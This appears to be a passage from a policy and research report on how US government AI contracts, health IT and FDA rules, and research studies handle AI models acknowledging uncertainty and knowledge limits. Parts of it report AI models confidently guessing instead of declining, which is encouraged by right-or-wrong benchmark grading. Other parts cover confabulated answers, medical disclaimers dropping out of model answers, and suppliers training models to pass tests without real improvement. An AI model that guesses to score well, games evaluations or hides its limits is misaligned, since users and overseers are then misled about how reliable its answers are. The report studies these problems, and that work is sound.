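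The Energy clause also narrows a useful test from the OMB memo. The memo suggested comparing a model's answers to ambiguous and straightforward questions to measure its bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, while the clause specifies the comparison only "for ideological neutrality". The clause separately requires benchmarks of accuracy and reliability in subjects relevant to the government's use, but an accuracy score does not show whether wrong answers came with a warning.

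A provision on human accountability keeps some of the order's requirement that answers acknowledge uncertainty. It bars the supplier from designing a system that "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability or authority". A chatbot that hides a conflict between two pages arguably obscures those limits. But the provision is general, and a department that wanted every answer to acknowledge uncertainty could have kept the order's wording.

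The provision most relevant to the age of a model's information requires the supplier to give advance written notice of material changes to training data sources, as far as it knows and can disclose them, if the changes are likely to affect factuality. An agency might learn from such a notice that a new model has newer data, but the clause does not require the supplier to state a knowledge cutoff.

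It also leaves out the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories. The department found applying the policy to research too complicated for now, and promised further guidance.

### Three versions from the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy goods and services, so its wording can affect many purchases. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, kept the order's sentence on uncertainty almost unchanged. It required the contractor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system complied.

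Two other provisions of that draft would have affected how a system could disclose its limits. The first required a system that used retrieval to identify its sources, with direct links and relevant excerpts. It did not require the sources' dates, but an official could have followed the links to look for them. The draft also barred a system from refusing to produce an output because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A supplier that had set its chatbot to abstain below some level of confidence might have had to argue that the threshold was not such a policy, so it would have been safer for the chatbot to answer with a caveat.

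GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted that it replaced "commercial efforts" with "ensure". Contractors would now have to succeed rather than only try, which is difficult with a system that may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The draft was more lenient in other respects. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it capped what a contractor would pay to decommission a system and required GSA to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) noted that GSA also removed a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which had appeared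 in the March draft.

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. It then issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported the new text on 1 October in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contracting officers could use the text immediately, and it took effect on 19 October.

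| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of effort | "Commercial efforts" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Uncertainty | System must acknowledge it | Kept | Kept, in a sentence about the contractor |
| Neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | Required, without that example | Ban on embedding partisan judgments removed; government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
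| Government's own tests | At any time | Kept | Kept |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if the cause was a breach of the principles | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

In the final text, the contractor "must use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete ...".

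The executive order requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty, but in GSA's final sentence the subject of the second "must" is the contractor. Read literally, GSA's wording makes the duty stricter in one way, because "reasonable efforts" no longer softens it, but also easier to meet, because a contractor could claim to have acknowledged uncertainty in a manual. GSA almost certainly meant that the model's answers must acknowledge uncertainty. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), a later article on reactions to the clause, treats "reasonable efforts" as covering uncertainty too. Formal rulemaking would be a good opportunity to rewrite the sentence.

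GSA also narrowed the range of contracts the clause covers. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. It generally does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally. The clause would probably cover a chatbot that an agency buys to answer questions about benefits. GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the large set of standing contracts that agencies use to buy commercial products.

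The class deviation stays in place until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, so the duty to acknowledge uncertainty could remain in GSA contracts after the OMB memo expires in December 2027.

### What a buyer can do with the clause

The best argument for putting the duty in a contract is that the buyer can enforce it. Users cannot enforce OpenAI's Model Spec, but a federal agency can stop using a product that breaches its contract. Under the Energy clause, the agency can also give the supplier a deadline for correcting a breach. If the supplier misses the deadline, the agency can withhold payment for the affected work or record the failure in evaluations that count towards future contracts.

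GSA's final clause lets the government test the system as its own users receive it. Testing a separate copy of the model would reveal much less about the service people use, because the same model may acknowledge uncertainty less often with a different system prompt or a poorer search index. Contractors must make best efforts to provide the tools for this testing, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers.

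The clause is also useful when a supplier replaces a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency could use that time to check whether the new model discloses conflicting sources as well as the old one did. Zava notes that the period is of little use to a buyer without its own tests.

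Once contractors identify a change that materially degrades performance or truthfulness, they must report it within seven days. By then, users may have been getting worse answers for weeks. The Energy clause calls for advance notice of changes that are reasonably likely to affect factuality, which is better for users if the supplier can predict the effect.

The March draft's rule on sources survived in a weaker form. According to Zava, the contractor must provide a summary of the system's recorded steps, including the sources it retrieved, through a documented software interface. This applies only to the extent that the system performs and records those steps. An administrator could learn from the summary that the chatbot had relied on last year's page, but the carer would probably never see the summary.

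### The missing definition of "acknowledge"

Neither M-26-04 nor GSA's March draft defines "acknowledge". If the carer's chatbot finds two figures, the answer "84 euros, though an older page lists 80" clearly counts. "84 euros, but please check important facts" might count, and a supplier could try to argue that a permanent warning below the chat window does too. It is also unclear how much disagreement makes information contradictory. An outdated charity leaflet may give a different figure from the ministry's page, but the leaflet may not be a reliable source. A model that mentioned every disagreement would produce so many warnings that users might ignore the important ones.

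Evaluators have ways to measure whether systems disclose uncertainty, but GSA has left the choice of test to the government. The March draft expressly allowed the government to keep its test questions and methods secret. In its comments on the June draft, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". It wanted widely available evaluation methods and a duty limited to commercially reasonable efforts.

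GSA partly accepted the second request, since "reasonable efforts" is much closer than "ensure" to what the association wanted. The association has a fair point about the testing standard, because a supplier cannot design for a requirement it has never seen. Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend, since a supplier that knew them could train its model to pass without improving its other answers. GSA could publish the scoring rules with a few worked examples and keep the rest of the questions private.

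The Energy Department's approach largely avoids this difficulty by requiring less. A buyer can verify that a warning exists without deciding whether each answer needed one.

### Suppliers that did not build the model

Many companies that sell AI to the government build products on other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents government contractors, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such companies cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or make its developer reveal intermediate steps. It asked for a safe harbour so that contractors would not be liable for breaches that resulted from a model provider's refusal to cooperate. Palantir, a data company, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's system behaves, and urged GSA to withdraw the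 rule (quoted in Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

The June draft required contractors to pass the clause's duties on to others in the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that these duties could reach developers with no part in the main contract. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know that the government is using it, and may never receive any government data. Nvidia argued that the obligations should apply to whoever handles the data instead of whoever made the model.

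OMB had already recognised part of this problem when Vought told agencies that resellers and integrators generally have less information than the original developer, and that what they can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. GSA's final clause moves partway towards Nvidia's position by requiring contractors to pass its duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor must use best efforts in vetting them but remains responsible for implementing the clause, so GSA did not grant the safe harbour the Coalition wanted.

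The objection is stronger for some duties than for others. A company that resells access to a model cannot retrain it or learn everything about its training data. But a company that builds the carer's chatbot usually writes the system prompt, chooses which pages the search covers and designs the screen. It can instruct the model to mention conflicting figures, and it can display the date of each page. "Reasonable efforts" to "configure" a model seems a fair standard for that work. A separate problem is that the developer's warnings may not reach this company.

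### The neutrality rule

Like the executive order, GSA's drafts before the final version put the duty to acknowledge uncertainty beside a ban on ideological bias. Commenters complained that the "unbiased AI principles" were vague. When GSA removed the term from most of the clause, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah". Tillipman thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually, although the executive order limited how far GSA could go. Contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks.

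A contract could impose either duty without the other. Even the OMB memo says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and the same is surely true of a chatbot that gives benefit rates. Combining the duties makes the uncertainty rule easier to distrust, because an official who disliked a well-established finding could call the evidence "contradictory" and treat a plain statement of the finding as a breach.

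Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, saw a similar risk in the final wording. Will reported that Anex-Ries thought an administration could interpret accuracy, objectivity and uncertainty broadly to advance a political agenda, but believed the shorter text left less room for this than the drafts had. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological. A GSA spokesperson told Will, in general terms, that the agency had used the comments to clarify definitions and obligations. The agency has not published definitions of "acknowledge" or "unsolicited ideological content" that would let a supplier predict how an official will judge an answer.

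## What do health rules require, and do medical answers carry their limits?

US rules for medical software describe knowledge limits in more detail than the federal purchasing terms do, but the software rules apply to tools sold to hospitals and clinicians. They largely do not cover people who ask a general chatbot a medical question. The most detailed of these rules will lose its main provisions on 28 December 2026.

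### What HTI-1 told hospitals about a predictive tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. Over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A condition of certification therefore affects nearly every hospital, even though only software developers have to meet it.

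In late 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which added conditions for "predictive decision support interventions". These tools use patterns learned from data to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From January 2025, a developer that supplied such a tool as part of its certified software had to provide 31 "source attributes", which together make up a model card. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists them all. The following attributes bear most directly on limits.

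| Attribute | What the developer had to describe | Could the developer mark it "not available"? |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope use | Tasks, situations or populations for which it cautions against using the tool | No |
| Known risks | Known risks and limitations, and inappropriate settings or uses | No |
| Relevance of training data | How the data relates to the setting where hospitals will use the tool | No |
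| External validity | Performance on data from a different source than the training data | Yes |
| Local validity | Performance on local data | Yes |
| Monitoring | How, and how often, someone checks that the tool is still valid | No |
| Update schedule | How, and how often, the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Yes |

Suppose a hospital in a farming town buys records software with a sepsis alert that the developer trained on adults at a city teaching hospital. In the model card, the developer should warn against using the alert for children if it knows the alert is unsuitable for them, and should describe how relevant the city data is to the intended setting. The developer should also report how the alert performs on local patients or make clear that no such figure is available.

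The "not available" mark is useful because it discloses that evidence is missing. HTI-1 made developers show some of the gaps in their testing, whereas the Energy Department's contract clause covers only "known" limitations. But a developer could mark several of the most demanding items as unavailable and keep its certification, so a complete model card could contain little evidence that the tool worked.

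HTI-1 did less to show whether a predictive tool was out of date. The update schedule shows how often a developer intends to update a tool, but not when it last did so, and none of the 31 attributes is the date of the training data. ONC's separate, shorter list for "evidence-based" tools, which apply a published guideline or research finding, does include the release date and any revision date of the tool or its reference source. A pharmacist could therefore see that a dosing rule came from a 2019 guideline and look for a newer one, but might never find out that a predictive tool was trained on patients from 2019.

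Certified software also had to give "a limited set of identified users" access to this information, and ONC (2024) explained that hospitals, as the developer's clients, decided whether to restrict access. If a hospital had bought a predictive tool from another company, the records software only had to provide fields where staff could record the attributes, and those fields could stay empty. The rule did not require any of the listed attributes to appear in the alert itself.

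### Why ONC dropped the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card requirement, less than a year after it took effect. The proposal, HTI-5, would have eliminated 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven more. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that the final version, released on 26 October 2026, eliminates only 14. It still removes the model card requirement.

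Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the paragraphs the rule removes, which cover the source attributes, users' access to them, and the developer's duty to analyse and reduce each predictive tool's risks. Pennic describes this as the end of the predictive requirements, but the same paragraphs also contain the list for evidence-based tools. If ONC removed them in full, the duty to give a guideline's revision date ends too. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office (GAO), most of the rule takes effect on 28 December and three of its amendments on 1 January 2027.

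Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons. Clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, and the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its proposal. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues more generally that removing unnecessary requirements will give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need.

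Low use of the cards during treatment is poor evidence of their value to the hospital staff responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Some public comments pointed out that these staff are the real readers, according to Nonalgorithmic, and a large majority of the comments opposed the removal. The staff may need a card only when the hospital chooses a tool and again when it reviews one. Clinicians may well have rarely opened the cards, since a nurse who has just received a sepsis alert has no time to read 31 descriptions, but HTI-1 required access only for a limited group that the hospital could choose.

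The Department of Health and Human Services estimates that the final rule will save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7%. That estimate covers the whole rule, including at least 13 criteria unrelated to predictive tools, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the model cards cost more than they were worth. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for records-software developers, welcomed several of ONC's adjustments in its statement on the rule but did not mention model cards.

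California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was among the opponents. In a letter to ONC, he compared the model card to a nutrition label (California Attorney General, 2026), and HealthLeaders quoted him calling it "one of the most significant guardrails" at the federal level. The comparison is reasonable, but a food company can measure the sugar in a product once for every customer, whereas a sepsis alert may work well in one hospital and badly in the next. For a particular hospital, the most valuable attribute was probably performance on local data, which developers could mark as unavailable.

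The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) called the criterion the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records, and argued that dropping it would weaken oversight. Hospitals can replace part of it by contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the attributes in every purchase agreement and again with each model update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer specialists, and is more likely to differ from the places where developers train their tools.

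A contract would not remove the need to check how a tool performs in use. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved at least 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. WISeR is an insurance programme, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of hospital tools, but it shows that a buyer can learn much from records of actual use that is not in a description of a tool's purpose.

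### What the FDA wants clinicians to know

In 2016, Congress exempted much clinical software from device regulation through the 21st Century Cures Act, so ONC's argument that the FDA already covers the safety of algorithms is only partly right. Under the Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must work with medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines. Its purpose must be to support health professionals. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

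The fourth condition makes exemption depend partly on disclosure. The FDA explains how to meet it in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The developer should state which clinicians and patients the software is for, and what input data it needs and of what quality. The developer should also explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data the developer used and how well the algorithm performed in validation. Clinicians should be able to judge from this whether the data represents their own patients. The developer should identify groups on whom the software is untested or for whom its performance varies widely.

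Unlike HTI-1, the guidance also covers individual answers. The software's output should include relevant unknowns about the patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data. If a program recommends a dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body, and the patient's record has no recent kidney test, the recommendation should mention the missing test. This is much more practical than a general duty to acknowledge uncertainty, because the developer knows which inputs the program needs and ordinary software can check whether they are there.

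An out-of-date guideline is harder to catch this way. The patient's record may be complete and the program may follow its guideline correctly, even though a medical society has since reversed the recommendation. Researchers use such reversals to test whether systems can recognise stale sources. A clinician who can see the guideline and its date has a fair chance of noticing the problem, but the FDA's main recommendations focus more on whether data is good and representative than on how old it is.

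In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a single specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the January revision, the agency intends not to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares developers from adding implausible alternatives. It also makes the statement of limits more important, because a clinician who sees only one option has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

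In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI products that are medical devices, covering them from design to monitoring after sale. It recommends that the labelling describe known limitations, even ones too minor for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users should know this before they rely on the output for another such patient. The draft also recommends model cards for devices and includes a sample, though in the same year another part of the health department proposed to stop requiring model cards in records software.

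Nonalgorithmic argues that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum. That is slightly too pessimistic, because a developer that hides the basis for its recommendations risks losing the exemption from review. But the guidance is not binding, and developers of exempt software do not have to submit anything to the FDA before selling it. A hospital will usually have to check for itself whether a developer has followed the guidance.

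### Medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers

These rules give little help to someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms. HTI-1 covered tools in certified records software, and the Cures Act exemption is for software that supports health professionals. Software that advises patients can be a medical device, depending largely on the use its maker intends. Developers of general chatbots typically avoid presenting them as diagnostic tools, and the FDA has not generally regulated them as devices.

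For these users, the most visible medical warning has been a sentence in the answer, such as "I am not a doctor" or "this is not a substitute for professional advice". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how often models included such a sentence. They tested 15 models, released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, on 500 medical questions in text and 1,500 medical images, divided equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions.

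The share of text answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and just under 1% for 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025. By then, most of the models gave no disclaimers.

The direction of the change is clear, but the yearly figures are rough, even though they are given to decimal places. The study covered fifteen models over four years, so each year includes only a few. Disclaimer use also varied widely by developer, with Google's models including disclaimers most often and DeepSeek's never, so part of the year-to-year change may reflect which companies had released models. The study stops in 2025, and models in use at the end of 2026 may behave differently.

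The method is also fairly narrow. A search for disclaimers finds sentences about what the AI is or is not qualified to do, but it can miss an answer that names a specific limit, such as that the right dose depends on a kidney test the user hasn't mentioned. It leaves out notices that stay on the screen, so if a developer had moved its warning there, the study would have recorded only that the warning was gone from the answer.

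### Whether fewer disclaimers is a loss

A disclaimer could remind users that they are not talking to a clinician, or it could show them which answers need checking. A permanent notice can remind users about as well as a repeated sentence, although experiments on users are needed to establish whether either changes what people do. Whether disclaimers show users what to check depends on which answers include one.

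Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 100 wrong. If it adds a disclaimer to 260 answers at random, about 26 of those will be wrong. That is one in ten, the same rate as among the answers without a disclaimer, so the disclaimer doesn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. If it were removed, users would lose little beyond the general reminder.

Now suppose the chatbot puts the same 260 disclaimers on its weakest answers, and 80 of the 100 wrong answers carry one. An answer with a disclaimer then has a 31% chance of being wrong, compared with less than 3% for one without. Removing these disclaimers would be a serious loss, even though 26% of answers carry one in both cases.

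The results in Sharma and colleagues suggest that models placed disclaimers closer to randomly than on their weakest answers. Models gave them more often for questions about mental health than for medical emergencies, drug interactions or laboratory results, even though a wrong answer about combining two drugs can do severe harm. These are averages for whole subjects, so a model could still have placed its few disclaimers on the weakest answers within each subject.

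The best defence of the decline in disclaimers is that answers have improved, so there is less to warn about. On HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test in which physicians wrote the marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations, the company's GPT-4o model scored 32% and its later o3 model scored 60%. These scores cover communication as well as accuracy, and they come from the developer, but the improvement is large. Sharma and colleagues also found that models which interpreted medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers.

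This defence doesn't fully explain the size of the drop. Disclaimers in text answers became about 27 times rarer between 2022 and 2025. If errors had fallen as fast, a model that got 30% of questions wrong in 2022 would have a successor that got about 1% wrong in 2025. That seems unlikely, particularly for mammograms and X-rays. Developers probably also trained their models to give fewer warnings because users found them tiresome, though the counts alone cannot establish the reason.

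The table compares the protection that each kind of product offers.

| Product | Limits in documentation | Limits in the individual answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive tool in certified records software | 31 attributes, for users the hospital chooses | None required | HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 |
| Clinical software exempt from device rules | Intended patients, data, validation and untested groups | Missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data | FDA guidance, revised January 2026 |
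| AI-enabled medical device | Performance and known limitations | Depends on the device | FDA draft guidance, January 2025, alongside general labelling rules |
| General chatbot answering a medical question | Nothing specific to medicine | A disclaimer in about 1% of tested answers from 2025 models | Developers' own policies |

Professional users get the most information, though they are best able to spot a bad recommendation without it. Bringing back "I am not a doctor" would do little to correct this. If someone who takes lisinopril for blood pressure asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen, a useful answer would explain that the combination can harm the kidneys, that the risk is higher for people with kidney disease, and that the user hasn't said whether they have it. That missing detail is a limit in the sense of the FDA's guidance, and pointing it out gives the user something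 specific to ask a pharmacist.

A regulator could ask chatbots for the same thing, but it would be harder for them than for a dosing program with a fixed list of inputs. A chatbot has only what the user typed, so it must work out which facts matter for the question and whether any are missing.

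## How can a model tell that it does not know, and why does it answer anyway?

A chatbot can warn that it lacks a fact only if its workings or output differ when the fact is missing. Researchers look for that difference in the probabilities of the model's words, the agreement among repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, and activity inside the network. All of these give some indication of whether the model knows the answer. Models still often answer when they should not, probably in large part because developers have trained and graded them in ways that reward guessing.

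### Token probabilities

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability a model gives the tokens (fragments of text) in its answer. If the carer asks for the weekly rate and the model gives "84" a probability of 0.60 and "80" 0.35, the model is far from certain. For longer answers, software multiplies or averages the token probabilities.

These figures can be quite good straight after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model systematically gave too much probability to the statements it rated likelier, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training would make that change. They reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement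 learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, add another difficulty. Once the steps conclude that the rate is 84 euros, "84" is almost certain to follow, however shaky the steps were. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The probability of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of 36 percentage points, but it was slightly better than any other method tested at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a pair with one of each, the right answer had the higher probability 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. On mathematics problems this fell to 52%, so the signal's usefulness depends heavily on the task.

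A token's probability also measures how likely the text is to continue that way, not whether it is true, so an out-of-date rate can have a high probability. Many companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities at all. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, list this as a practical barrier. They also found that thresholds based on token probabilities were unreliable when users' questions differed from the ones used to set the thresholds.

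### Agreement among repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model with no firm basis for an answer tends to give a different one each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for such answers, which are arbitrary and often contradict each other.

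Software first has to group the answers by meaning, because "84 euros" and "€84 a week" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In its simplest form it is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For the model that answers 84 six times and 80 four times, this comes to 0.97. Ten identical answers score 0 and ten different ones score 3.32. Without the grouping, ten differently worded versions of "84 euros" would also score 3.32, and the model would look clueless when it was in fact certain.

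Comparing even two answers to the same question is useful. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models each answer the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores in the article, so they may be off by a percentage point.

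| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's right answers by 7 points and its wrong answers by 30, which most users would accept. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the least, partly because it already declined about a third of the questions. The check roughly triples the number of runs and misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as giving the old rate every time.

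### Confidence stated in words

A developer can also instruct the model to give a confidence percentage with its answer. This works with any model, and the user can read the result directly. But the model generates the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may not reflect the token probabilities or the agreement among samples.

A model's stated confidence can be uninformative. Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with ordinary reinforcement learning. It then got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right, with a calibration error of 37 points. The two figures add up to 100, and the study's other measures fit the same pattern, so the model's stated confidence was in effect 100% for every answer.

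Older research is somewhat more encouraging. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, who found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on people's ratings. They also describe a hybrid method, in which the developer asks the model whether an answer is "true" or "false" and reads off the probability of "true".

### Features that mark a name as known

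The last signal comes from inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break these lists down into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing the activity of these features changed whether the chat version of the model declined to answer. The researchers had found the features in the version that had only been pretrained, so training the model for conversation seems to have reused an existing mechanism for refusals. The features also interfered with later parts of the network that normally carry facts about the name to the end of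 the question, where the model starts its answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a question activates features that lead the model to say it does not know. A familiar name in the question activates "known entity" features that suppress this default, and the model answers. The default stays in place when the name is unfamiliar.

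The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the name Michael Jordan rightly switches off the refusal. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can switch it off too, even when the model lacks the fact the user wants, and the model then makes up an answer. The carer's question has the same risk, because the model's training data probably contains the benefit's name thousands of times but hardly ever mentions the supplement in the North.

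The signal also depends on things other than what the model knows. In a later experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, instructing a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" feature for a question that it could otherwise answer. A model can also recognize something and be wrong about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested a small Google model in Arabic, since Ferrando and colleagues had tested their interventions only in English. The model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the steering mechanism worked on this false belief just as it did on true ones. These features seem to show only that the model has an answer to give, whether or not it is correct.

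### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, give a two-part explanation of why models answer even when they don't know. They argue first that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their proof compares generating statements with the easier job of classifying them. Suppose a test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and the model must tell them apart. It can do so by calling a statement valid whenever it gives the statement more than a certain probability. Spelling follows patterns, so the model will rarely misclassify a misspelt word. Birthdays follow none, so for a person absent from the training text the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The proof links the two error rates:

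generation errors ≥ 2 × classification errors − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is tiny for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. A related result concerns facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

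The supplement in the North could easily be such a fact if only one regional page mentions it. The old national rate is different because it appears on many pages and was once correct. The theory assumes that a question has one fixed answer, so it doesn't cover errors that arise when the answer changes.

The theorem also does not make false answers inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never err. The theorem applies only to models that closely imitate their training text, which this program would not do. Later stages of training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it lacks a fact.

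### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training doesn't do this, because developers compare models on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer with factual errors.

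Under such grading a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn 0, so a model with a 1% chance of being right does better to guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and scoring as follows: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

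p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. This is the same calculation that showed when an uncertain benefit rate was worth acting on, with the penalty standing in for the harm of a wrong answer.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of answering when 60% sure | Value of answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
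| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

When t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% confident. With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises it. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, and the 2026 article uses 3.)

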